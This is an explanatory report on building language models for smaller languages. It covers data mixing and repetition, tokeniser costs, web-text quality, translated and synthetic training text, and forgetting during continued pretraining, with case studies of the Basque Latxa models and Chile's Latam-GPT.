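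Some languages can also get worse even when the average does not. When Dag and colleagues expanded one model from 50 languages to 200, it took 1.92 times the compute to bring the average loss of the original 50 back to its old level. At that point, 32 of the 50 still had a higher loss than before. Bringing all 50 back to their old levels took 2.32 times the compute. A country that joins a regional model should therefore ask how well the model performs in its own language.

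English, like other added languages, does harm mainly when it displaces text in the other languages. With a total of 100 billion tokens in 30 languages, Foroutan and colleagues found that performance in the other languages did not fall until English reached about 40 per cent of the text. When they kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English, even a 60 per cent English share did no harm. So the 64 per cent English in the first SEA-LION's training text need not have hurt its performance in Southeast Asian languages, provided that it did not displace usable local text. Introducing the languages in stages made no lasting difference to performance in the other languages.

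### Repeating scarce text

Many languages do not have enough text for even one long training run. The MADLAD-400 data set, for example, has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but eventually it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text.

The usual rule has been to stop after about four passes through the same text. It comes from 2023 experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others that repeated all of the training text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues repeated only the scarce language and mixed it with fresh English. In more than 2,000 runs, mostly with German limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20. Tests with French and Swahili gave consistent results.

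The number of passes a model makes over its text in a scarce language is that language's share of the training tokens, times the total tokens, divided by the unique tokens in that language. With only 50 million unique German tokens available, a model with 101 million weights did best when German made up 9.5 per cent of its training text, and one with 539 million weights did best at 1.9 per cent. The larger model read over five times as many tokens in total, so both shares amount to around 20 passes. A fixed share, such as 10 per cent, would have made the larger model read its German text about 100 times.

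Adding English to the training text can improve a model's Arabic as well as delay memorisation. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with or without English. At 1.43 billion weights, the mixed model had the same Arabic loss as a model trained on 3.2 times as much Arabic alone. English helped more on a test of easy school science questions in Arabic, where adding it was equivalent to having 8.1 times as much Arabic, or 13.4 times after the team tuned the training settings. The best mixed model answered 41.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.6 per cent for the Arabic-only model and 25 per cent for guessing.

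These gains are consistent with the negative transfer scores in ATLAS. Its single-language models were trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, so a partner language could add much less than it could to 200 million tokens of Arabic.

Jeha and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger on the science test than in the loss because English supplies facts that the small Arabic collection lacks. That is plausible, but they made the test by machine-translating English questions, which favours knowledge found in English text. A test on the history of Oman might show a much smaller gain. Their result also means that studies that measure only loss, such as ATLAS, can underestimate what a second language adds.

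### Adapting a model or starting from scratch

To get a model for a single language, Longpre and colleagues either trained one with 2 billion weights from scratch on that language or continued training a multilingual model of the same size, which had already been trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages. The adapted model had the lower loss at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion further tokens, depending on the language.

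Many languages do not have 144 billion tokens of text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a web collection of 30 trillion tokens, probably the largest that anyone can download. The table shows how many times a model would have to train on all of the collection's text in a language to reach the lower end of the crossover range.

| Language | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 (billions) | Passes needed for 144 billion |
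|---|---|---|
| French | 584 | less than 1 |
| Czech | 126 | 1.1 |
| Ukrainian | 81 | 1.8 |
| Finnish | 73 | 2.0 |
| Norwegian | 52 | 2.8 |
| Catalan | 22 | 6.5 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 45 |

The two studies use different tokenisers, so the numbers of passes over the text are approximate. Training from scratch on Finnish alone looks feasible, but Basque text would have to be repeated far more often than is useful for a single-language model. The Vietnamese PhoGPT and the Malay MaLLaM, with 102 and 90 billion tokens, also fall short of the crossover if their developers used the text once, so adapting a good multilingual model would probably have given a lower loss.

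The range is a rough guide because it comes from models with 2 billion weights, and larger models need more text before starting from scratch becomes the better choice. Longpre and colleagues fitted a curve in which the compute at this crossover grows with the number of weights to the power 1.65. For a model with 8 billion weights, that implies roughly 350 to 700 billion tokens.

The comparison also used only one mix of languages for the starting model. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was trained on 36 times as many tokens as that model, and a stronger starting model would probably push the crossover further out. But the models trained from scratch saw only one language, and Jeha's results suggest that adding English would have made them more competitive when local text is scarce. The comparison measured loss in the target language, not benchmark scores or how much the adapted model got worse in its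 other languages.

### Languages that the tokeniser splits into more pieces

*The African Language Tax* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users who pay by the token therefore pay more for the same answer in languages that need more tokens, and they cannot change the tokeniser without changing the model.

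*The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on 16 African languages. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word, by up to 18.5 percentage points for each additional token. But the link was statistically significant in only about half of the combinations of model and subject. It also may not be causal, because languages that a tokeniser splits into more tokens usually have little training text too.

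The single-language models in ATLAS give cleaner evidence. ATLAS trained some with a tokeniser made for their language and others with a shared multilingual one, each with about 64,000 entries. The shared tokeniser generally made training less efficient, most of all for English.

The added cost of training is less clear. *The Token Tax* says training costs four times as much when the number of tokens per word doubles. The usual approximation, that compute is proportional to weights times tokens, implies that the same text would cost only twice as much. The fourfold figure fits only the part of the computation that compares every token with every other.

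Splitting words into more tokens also makes a national data set look larger when its size is given in tokens. Ten billion tokens contain 5 billion words at two tokens per word, but only 2.5 billion at four.

Giving poorly served languages more of the tokeniser's vocabulary partly remedies the problem. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites work that cut the number of tokens per word in these languages by 15 to 30 per cent this way. Another partial remedy is to use models that read raw bytes, which need no such vocabulary but must process longer sequences. Projects that train from scratch do not always make their own tokeniser. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Switzerland's Apertus uses the one from the French company Mistral.

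### Poor web text

Token counts also don't measure whether the text is good, or even in the right language. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited multilingual collections taken from the web, and later audits show that the quality problems it found persist. For *HPLT 3.0*, native or fluent speakers checked random samples in 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents per language. The table gives 95 per cent confidence ranges for some of these languages. "Artefacts" are items such as menu entries and cut-off text, and "unnatural" text includes keyword lists and obvious machine translation.

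| Language | Wrong language (%) | Artefacts (%) | Unnatural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75 | 52–62 | 3–8 |
| Asturian | 19–31 | 2–9 | 2–8 |
| Yoruba | 4–11 | 7–16 | 0–5 |
| Hindi | 0–4 | 20–33 | 1–6 |
| Japanese | 0–1 | 47–61 | 13–23 |
| English | 0–1 | 29–43 | 0–5 |

Most of the "Bosnian" text was Serbian, and Spanish often turned up in the Asturian text. A Bosnian project that trusted the label would think it had three or four times as much Bosnian text as it really had. The other two columns are less reliable, because the checkers disagreed about what counts as unnatural. One marked 34 per cent of the Czech texts as unnatural, and another marked 1 per cent.

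Text in small languages has further problems that language labels don't show. Oepen and colleagues found that Bible websites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 of their language collections, many of them African. A model trained on such text would learn a lot about scripture but very little about everyday subjects such as renting a flat. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked the text available in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, and concluded that it only appeared abundant. The good text came mostly from western varieties and used conflicting spelling systems, so a model trained on it could still write the eastern varieties badly.

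Cleaning the training text can help a good deal. To test each cleaning step for FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained two identical models with 1.46 billion weights, one on the text before the step and one on the text after it. They did this in each of nine languages, from French to Telugu. Every step improved the results overall, although the benefit of removing duplicates varied a lot between languages. Finally, restoring extra copies of some documents, based on their quality and how often they had appeared on the web, improved the results further.

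The language identifier gives each document a confidence score, and the team set a minimum score for each language. This threshold was one standard deviation below the language's median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Languages with a close relative tend to get lower scores, so a single strict threshold would discard much of their genuine text.

Strict filters can also make a model worse by leaving too little text. Sedova and colleagues compared filters on English web pages, repeating the selected text alongside unfiltered text. After 30 billion tokens, the model that repeated only the top 1 per cent had a loss of 2.80, while one with a broader selection from the top 10 per cent reached 2.33 (lower is better). A project with little local text may therefore do better to accept some mediocre pages than to repeat the best ones too often. It can also add translated text. Oepen and colleagues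 are machine-translating high-quality English documents to produce training text for smaller languages.

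## Can translated text replace text written in the country?

Text translated from English can replace native text for many standard tests, and models trained on it sometimes score higher. It is a poor substitute when a task depends on idiom or local knowledge. Its overall value is harder to judge because most experiments compare translations of carefully selected English documents with ordinary local web pages, and use tests that also come from English.

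### Why projects translate

Translation can multiply the text available in a small language. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 4.8 trillion translated tokens in 36 mostly European languages. The collection has 178 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 1 billion in the native web collection HPLT 3.0, and 152 billion of Icelandic, compared with 6 billion. The two collections are about the same size for Swedish, and the native one is over five times larger for German.

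The team translated the same sample of 155 million English documents, about 100 billion tokens, into each of the 36 languages. So the 4.8 trillion tokens contain roughly as much information as 100 billion English tokens. The translations help a Maltese model a lot, but training one model on all 36 languages would repeat much the same documents 36 times.

Translation also lets a project select its source text more strictly for quality. The English web is so large that the team could limit itself to documents from the top-scoring part of Nemotron-CC, an English web collection. Filtering Maltese text as strictly would leave very little of it.

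The energy needed for translation depends on the program. Large language models used about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours to translate into 16 languages, an average of 86,000 per language, while small specialised translation models used 1,200 to 2,600 per language. In a small blind test, human raters clearly preferred the large models' translations, but Swedish models trained on either kind of translation scored almost the same on standard tests.

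### What translation loses

A Norwegian translation of an American page about renting a flat still describes American leases. A translated data set also has the same mix of subjects as the English web, and filtering for quality favours factual, formal prose over dialect and everyday speech. Norwegian idioms will be rare because nothing in the English text prompts their use.

Translated text also tends to have a smaller vocabulary and to keep traces of the source language. Linguists call this translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, studied the effect in English, which has many good tests. She trained small models on English text machine-translated from 24 languages and compared them with a model trained on native English.

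Kunz measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 11.8 on news text, and the best models trained on translated text had 13.3. On web pages the gap was wider, 15.3 against 21.0, but the native model's training text came from the same collection as those pages. Machine translation is also easier into English than into a smaller language, so training on translated text could harm a Maltese model more.

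Adding a small amount of native text can undo some of the harm done by training on translated text. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained Indonesian and Tamil models on native text, on translated English, or on translated English followed by a smaller amount of native text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for their largest models, which have 774 million weights. "Inference" means judging whether one sentence follows from another.

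| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian, inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Indonesian, toxic language | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Tamil, sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Tamil, inference | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

Recognising toxic language depends on knowing how Indonesians insult each other, and adding a billion native tokens recovered only a third of the performance lost by training on translations. The other results favour translation, but the comparison is uneven. The Tamil model in the last column was trained on 7.3 billion tokens and the native one on 5 billion. The team also fine-tuned every model on translated examples of each task, which may have given an advantage to the models already trained on translations.

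### Models trained on MultiSynt/MT

To test their collection, Idahl and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. One group read the translations, and the other read native text from HPLT 2.0, the previous version of the HPLT collection. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the translated-text models reached the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens, 72 per cent fewer. After all 100 billion, they scored about 15 per cent higher. (If the native models averaged 40 points, that would mean 46.)

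The team trained each model only once, but a lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that translation caused it. The translated documents came from the best part of the English web, while the native text was not filtered as strictly. Idahl and colleagues accept that better source documents could explain the whole gain.

In Norwegian, the results depended on the test. Two models trained on native text did better than two trained on translations at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. These tests are part of NorEval, a set that people created for Norwegian. The native-text models led throughout training in both written standards of Norwegian, and at the end they had the higher average over all 33 tasks.

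The translated-text models did better on two tests of common sense and elementary science, which people had adapted by hand from English for Norway. So a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same models by choosing different Norwegian tests.

The evidence on fluency also conflicts. When another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, compared continuations of sentences in five languages, the translated-text models did at least as well as the native-text ones. But in blind comparisons, people chose the native-text models more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and less often only in Norwegian Bokmål. The human evidence is weak because there were only 482 judgements, half of them for Swedish. Still, an automatic judge alone is not enough to show that a model writes natural Swedish.

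### How much depends on the documents

A small Swahili experiment separated the content of the English documents from their language. Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Lugha-Llama*, continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a billion tokens in several mixtures. They scored the results on a Swahili translation of MMLU questions:

- Native Swahili text alone gave 41.0 per cent.
- Replacing 40 per cent of it with educational web pages in English gave 42.6.
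- Using Swahili translations of such pages instead gave 46.0.
- The translated pages alone gave 43.8.

The best result came from mixing native text with translated educational pages, which suggests that the educational content matters and helps more in Swahili than in English. The scores are multiples of 0.2, which implies about 500 questions and a standard error of around 2 points on each score, so the 5-point gain over native text is more convincing than the smaller differences.

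*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested translated text in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic on models with 3 billion weights. Adding translations of random English documents barely helped, while adding translations of high-scoring ones raised results by 5.09 per cent over the baseline. The company's own curation for each language raised results further. DatologyAI sells this kind of work. Its full method can include translated and rephrased text, so the result does not show that well-filtered native text beats translation.

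### The Indian experiments

The largest open text collection for Indian languages consists entirely of translations. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes the collection, which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released in 2026 with 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 languages. The planned English source resembled exam preparation material more than a sample of what people write online. About 40 per cent of it was question-and-answer text generated from web pages, and much of the rest was mathematics, code and example instructions.

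For the twelve larger languages, Google's Gemma 4 translated the documents, scored its own translations from 0 to 100 and rewrote those that scored below 75. In Hindi, 93 per cent of the released material passed at the first attempt, compared with 57 per cent in Kannada. A model may score its own translations too generously, and people have checked some languages more thoroughly than others.

The team tested the data by continuing to train NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models. In the first experiments, they trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. The team ran each setting only once, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

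Training on almost any Indian text raised the model's score on MILU, the test built from Indian exam questions. The model scored 47.1 before this training, between 61.7 and 62.1 after training on three mixtures of native text, and 60.8 after training on an older set of translated Wikimedia pages. It scored 63.3 after training on a mixture of all these sources.

The team then combined the new translations with native web text and compared the result with a mixture of the public collections. The MILU score rose from 63.2 to 64.5, and scores also rose on three translated tests: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 40.2 to 41.8; ARC-Challenge, on school science, from 84.2 to 87.6; and GSM8K, on school mathematics, from 67.7 to 75.7. Because the public mixture already contained some older translations, these figures do not measure the effect of adding translations to purely native text.

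Separate experiments in Punjabi and Malayalam come closer to that. The team started with only web text, then made larger and larger pools of the new translations available.

| Translated pool | Punjabi MILU | Punjabi GSM8K | Malayalam MILU | Malayalam GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| 10 billion tokens | 63.1 | 78.2 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
| 20 billion tokens | 65.2 | 78.9 | not tested | not tested |
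| 30 billion tokens | 65.8 | 79.8 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| 50 billion tokens | not tested | not tested | 64.0 | 78.5 |

Most of the gain came with the first 10 billion translated tokens, so a project with a small budget need not translate everything. But training was fixed at 45 billion tokens, so a model with only web text probably had to repeat it more often. Some of the gain may therefore come from less repetition, since ATLAS also found that repeating text reduces its value.

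Many people type Indian languages in Latin letters, and training in the native script did little to prepare the model for this. With 50 billion tokens of translated text in Malayalam script available, the model scored 47.0 on a romanised version of MILU and 30.1 on romanised GSM8K. With romanised training text, it scored 64.4 and 73.1. The romanised text was converted from existing translations, so it added no new subject matter. The two training mixtures also differed in other ways, but a 43-point gap in mathematics is hard to explain without the difference in script.

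### How much Indian text to include

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also varied the total share of Indian text, native and translated together, in runs of 200 billion tokens. The last three columns show the change in English scores from the base model, in percentage points.

| Indian share | MILU | Average of four Indian-language tests | English GSM8K | English MATH-500 (Minerva) | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
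| 10% | 58.8 | 63.1 | −2.4 | −2.1 | +13.4 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 64.6 | −1.1 | −1.5 | +14.3 |
| 30% | 61.1 | 65.6 | −0.2 | −2.6 | +11.7 |

Indian-language scores rose with each increase in the Indian share, though the second increase raised them less than the first. Six of the twelve English scores were below the base model's at all three shares, by at most 2.6 points, while the BigCodeBench coding score improved a great deal. No score fell steadily as the Indian share grew.

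That pattern gives little reason to think the Indian text caused the losses. The English, mathematics and code also in the training mixture could have caused both the gains and the losses. A run with the same extra training and no Indian text would have separated the effect of the Indian text from that of the other data, but the team did not report one.

### Text that a model writes directly

A developer can ask a language model to write a new document based on an existing one instead of translating it. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, used both methods at the Indian company Krutrim to produce 540 billion tokens in ten languages. About 55 billion were translations, and models wrote most of the rest from English web documents, often in the style of textbooks or blog posts.

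The team trained two copies of a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens each. Indian text made up 30 per cent of the tokens, taken from the web for one copy and from the synthetic BhashaKritika data for the other. Their MILU scores were 28.3 and 28.2 per cent. The copy trained on synthetic text scored 1.4 points higher on sentiment, but 3.0 points lower on inference and 4.6 lower on recognising paraphrases.

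In a second experiment, a model was trained on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text. One version was then trained on the same text three more times, and another on synthetic text. Their scores differed by no more than a point on any test. However, both versions were close to guessing on most of the tests, with 23.5 and 23.6 per cent on the four-option MILU, so the experiment cannot establish whether the two kinds of text are equally good.

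### Are the gains real?

Translated training text and translated tests share a source culture, and often subjects and phrasing. Idahl and colleagues checked this by finding the 20 documents closest in meaning to each test question in the combined native and translated training collections. Translations made up 82 per cent of the closest documents for ARC-Challenge and 53 per cent for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending.

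The models probably did better on translated tests because selected English pages cover the same subjects as English tests, rather than because the models had seen the answers. When the team removed English documents that overlapped with the tests and trained a small English model on the rest, its scores barely changed. Coverage of those subjects would also help a Punjabi pupil with a mathematics problem, so a gain on a translated test can be real without showing any improvement in local knowledge.

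The Indian results fit this reading. In the main comparison, the gain was 8.0 points on GSM8K and only 1.3 on MILU. But in the Punjabi experiment the MILU score rose by 6.7 points, which is hard to attribute to translated tests. MILU covers broad exam knowledge, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the model learned more about Punjab. An audit also found translation defects in some MILU questions, so even this test includes some translated text.

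A similar problem affects fine-tuning. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning or Just Bad Multilingual* (2024) compared native and translated instruction data using eight models and nine tests. The choice of data affected results on several tests, especially for strong models. The paper recommends including native tests and tests in which the model writes its own answer.

To settle whether translated text can replace native text in pretraining, researchers would need to filter native and English documents equally strictly, match them for subject and type, and translate the English ones. They could then train identical models on equal amounts of native text, translated text and a mixture, repeating each run several times. They could test the models on locally written questions and have native speakers judge their writing. German has enough good native text for this, but Icelandic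 or Maltese may not. For the smaller languages, it would be more useful to compare repeating the good native text with mixing it with translations.

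## What is gained and lost when an existing model is trained further on local text?

Further training on local text tends to make a model better at the local language and at questions about the region, but worse at some of what it could already do. The loss varies widely. In the 2026 Indian experiments, no English score fell by more than 2.6 points. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model released the same year, scored almost 16 points below Meta's version of the same model on a Spanish reasoning test. Part of that gap may come from the fine-tuning that followed the training on regional text.

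### Why models forget

Continued pretraining measures only the model's errors on the new text. The weights that help it predict a Chilean court ruling may also help it solve an equation, and nothing in the procedure prevents a change that improves the first ability from damaging the second. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

For one small training step, the effect on the old abilities is roughly

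change in L_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

L_old is the loss on the old kind of text, and the learning rate η sets the size of each training step. The gradients g_old and g_new are the directions in weight space in which the loss on old and new text rises fastest. If they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step on new text also lowers the old loss, which is called transfer. If they point in opposite directions, the step raises the old loss.

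The most common remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old text into the new. If old text makes up a share ρ of the mixture, training minimises (1 − ρ) · L_new + ρ · L_old, so it now penalises damage to the old abilities. But developers who adapt an open model rarely have its original training text and must find a substitute. *Latxa* (2024) describes a family of Basque models built from Meta's Llama 2. As a substitute, the team used 500,000 random documents from The Pile, a public and mostly English collection. These came to 0.9 billion tokens in a training run of 10 billion.

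Developers can also lower the learning rate. Each step then does less damage, but the model also learns less from the new text.

A third remedy is to merge the weights of the model before and after the new training:

θ_merged = θ_old + α · (θ_new − θ_old)

With α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. A finished model is near a low point of the old loss, where damage grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so the halfway model has only about a quarter of the fully adapted model's damage. If the adapted model is near a low point of the new loss, by the same reasoning the halfway model keeps about three quarters of the gain. Real losses are less regular, especially when the weights have moved a long way, so developers need to test the merged model.

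### Basque text and Basque knowledge

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of a trade-off. It contains 4,756 trivia questions with three options each. About half concern Basque culture, such as the birthplace of a pelota champion, and the rest concern subjects of wider interest, such as the composer of the James Bond soundtrack. Professional translators produced an English version of the original Basque questions. The table gives the percentage of English questions that Llama 2 answered correctly before and after the Latxa team trained it on Basque.

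| Size of Llama 2 | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 41.5 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| 13 billion | 43.6 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| 70 billion | 49.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 73.6 |

The largest model gained over 13 points on questions about Basque culture asked in English, so it could use facts in English that it had learnt from Basque text. It scored slightly higher, 64.9 per cent, when the questions were in Basque. On the global questions in Basque, its score rose from 54.2 to 72.2 per cent, mostly because its Basque had improved.

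The smallest model lost the most on the global questions. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, and this model lost over a third of its lead over that score, while the largest model lost about 9 per cent of its lead. Etxaniz and colleagues tested these models without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot explain the changes.

Newer foreign models soon caught up on much of the local knowledge. Llama 3 70B, without extra Basque training, answered 59.6 per cent of the local questions correctly in English. This was three points below the adapted Llama 2, but Llama 3 led by 11 points on global questions. The adapted model had a larger lead on local questions in Basque, with 64.9 per cent correct against 57.4.

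A later Basque model starts from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*, its developers trained it on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque and found that it beat Meta's version by a large margin on Basque tests, particularly in conversation. It came third in a public contest between models, behind Claude and GPT-4. These results are preliminary and cover only Basque, so they do not show whether the model became worse in English.

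### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a much larger project of the same kind. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates it, and President Gabriel Boric presented the model on 10 February 2026. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B and continued its pretraining on about 230 billion words, or 297 billion tokens. A copy of the model card on Hugging Face lists material from 20 countries, on subjects from food and festivals to economics and medicine. The team then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

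The argument for training on local text is that regional names and dialect words rarely appear on the web. In the talk *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), who leads the project's pretraining team, argues that a model learns little about words that hardly ever appear in its training data, unless developers deliberately increase their share. Many of the project's texts came from universities, national libraries and parliaments and had never been part of a web crawl.

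Florez estimates that adapting Llama through continued pretraining cost $360,000, compared with $1.2 million for training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Extrapolating the ATLAS curve suggests that, for a model this large, training from scratch would outperform continued pretraining only after well over a trillion tokens.

CENIA released the weights on 1 June 2026 without any benchmark scores. Vladimir Araujo, a researcher who has worked on forgetting, then tested the model himself. Araujo (2026), in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, compared it with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and two newer foreign models less than half its size, all in Spanish:

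| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX (reasoning and academic knowledge) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (judging emotions) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
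| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |

Gemma scored lower on HeadQA than it would have by guessing, almost certainly because of a fault in the test run. Araujo also switched off the step-by-step reasoning of Gemma and Qwen, so these figures probably understate what the two newer models can do.

Araujo concludes that the regional text gave Latam-GPT knowledge the other models lacked, and suspects that continued pretraining caused most of the loss in general ability. Both are plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for them.

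### How much did the regional text teach?

Latam-GPT leads Meta's model by 1.9 points on CHOCLO. The lead appears at every level of difficulty, and with 104,847 questions it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But a single language model, GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether each answer matched the reference. If its mistakes favoured Latam-GPT's phrasing in two answers out of a hundred, the lead would disappear. Human graders could check for this bias on a few thousand answers.

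Most of the lead over the newer models also existed before the regional training. Latam-GPT beats Gemma by 8.2 points on CHOCLO, but Meta's original Llama model already beats Gemma by 6.3. Larger models generally store more rare facts, and both Llama models have more than twice as many weights as Gemma. So the result does not support Araujo's claim that the facts were absent from the newer models' training data.

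The two cultural tests also rank the models differently. CENIA generated CHOCLO from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and based Trueque on questions from Latin American users of a chat service. Gemma leads Latam-GPT by almost 13 points on Trueque. Latam-GPT leads Meta's model on the same test by 13 questions out of 500, which could be chance.

CHOCLO might also underestimate the benefit of the regional text. Facts in Wikidata are already online, while the project's most distinctive material came from archives that web crawlers had missed. A test built from those archives could show a larger gain, provided its questions did not just repeat the training documents.

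A third test of regional knowledge is inconclusive so far. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), who include CENIA researchers, used Wikipedia articles to make 23,499 multiple-choice questions about Latin America. They have not yet reported a score for Latam-GPT. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, answered 82.0 per cent of the Spanish questions correctly, slightly less than the French company Mistral's medium-sized general model, at 83.9 per cent.

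### Did the regional text cause the losses?

One version of Araujo's analysis, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, calls the Llama in the table Latam-GPT's base model. The other specifies that it is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The difference matters because the two models share a starting point, but Latam-GPT received regional pretraining and then CENIA's fine-tuning, while the Instruct model received only Meta's fine-tuning. If CENIA's fine-tuning was weaker, Latam-GPT could score lower even if continued pretraining did no harm. CENIA's fine-tuning could also account for the small gain on CHOCLO.

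Araujo replies that fine-tuning usually raises scores of this kind. Meta's fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the English MMLU by 4.3 points, from 79.3 to 83.6, which is much less than the gap of almost 16 points on MMLU-ProX. But MMLU-ProX derives from MMLU-Pro, which depends more on step-by-step reasoning than MMLU does, so good fine-tuning may raise scores more on it. A smaller project's fine-tuning may not help at all.

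Formatting faults could also lower the scores. The model card warns that changing the chat format can make answers worse or cause them to end incorrectly. A user who ran the official release through an online service reported that it kept repeating a word from its formatting template. A test that accepts only an exact answer would count such output as wrong. Gemma's strange result shows that faults of this kind could occur in Araujo's set-up.

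The project itself provides better evidence of forgetting. Florez reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 73 to 63 per cent during continued pretraining. To limit such losses, the team compared a learning rate of 0.0001, close to the highest in Llama's original training, with rates ten and a hundred times lower, both with replay of text on science and mathematics. Florez does not say whether the drop occurred in a trial or in the run that produced the public model. In at least one run, the model lost general ability before fine-tuning, so Araujo's suspicion is probably partly right.

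Outsiders cannot measure the effect of the regional text without the weights from before fine-tuning. In July 2026 the project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, offered only the fine-tuned model and a small tool for scoring text. CENIA could measure the effect by applying the same fine-tuning to the original Llama and comparing the result with Latam-GPT. In the model card, CENIA promised a technical report with details of its evaluation.

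### Adapting a model with smaller losses

The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat experiments show that long continued pretraining need not cause large losses. They used about two thirds as many further tokens as Latam-GPT, and the model's English got only slightly worse. At least 70 per cent of the training mixture was English, mathematics and code. NVIDIA had also built the starting model, so it was better placed than CENIA to choose replay text similar to the original training data.

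The two projects also differ in model size and tests, so the mixture may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the Indian team got most of the gain at low shares of local text, so a team worried about forgetting could start with a small share and raise it only while local scores keep improving.

AI Singapore used only merging and distillation for its Qwen-based SEA-LION 4.5. This approach lowers the risk of forgetting, but also gives the model less opportunity to gain knowledge from local documents.

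Developers need to test an adapted model in both English and the local language, and compare its scores with those of the model they started from. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between scores in the two languages was smaller for adapted models than for the average general model. But forgetting English would also shrink that gap, so the gap alone is not enough to judge an adapted model.

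### Are the data worth more than the model?

Araujo argues that a regional project's lasting product may be its data. Open models go out of date within months, while a good collection of regional text can improve every later model. Developers could also leave the model's weights unchanged and use retrieval, in which a program finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model. To include a new law, they would only have to add a document.

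The Basque results support part of this argument, since Llama 3 overtook the adapted Llama 2 on general questions and nearly matched its local knowledge in English. But Araujo did not test retrieval. A direct comparison would give Gemma access to the Latam-GPT text and ask it the same cultural questions, but CENIA had not yet published that text when the weights came out. CHOCLO could also become less useful as a test, because later models may memorise its answers once they are public.

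Supporters of regional models reply that ownership matters even when a foreign model scores higher. Florez asks who will decide what a model censors, what it costs and when its owner withdraws it. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) defines sovereign AI partly as a country's ability to keep its systems in line with its own laws and priorities.

Downloaded weights offer some of this control, because Meta cannot switch them off remotely, but Gemma and Qwen offer the same without any regional training. Latam-GPT also remains subject to Meta's licence, and the text it uses with permission amounts to only about 2 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens Llama had already been trained on. It also depends on a foreign company for computing. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure para el desarrollo de Latam* (2026) reports that the model runs on Microsoft's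 cloud and that Microsoft has promised $250,000 in credits until February 2027.

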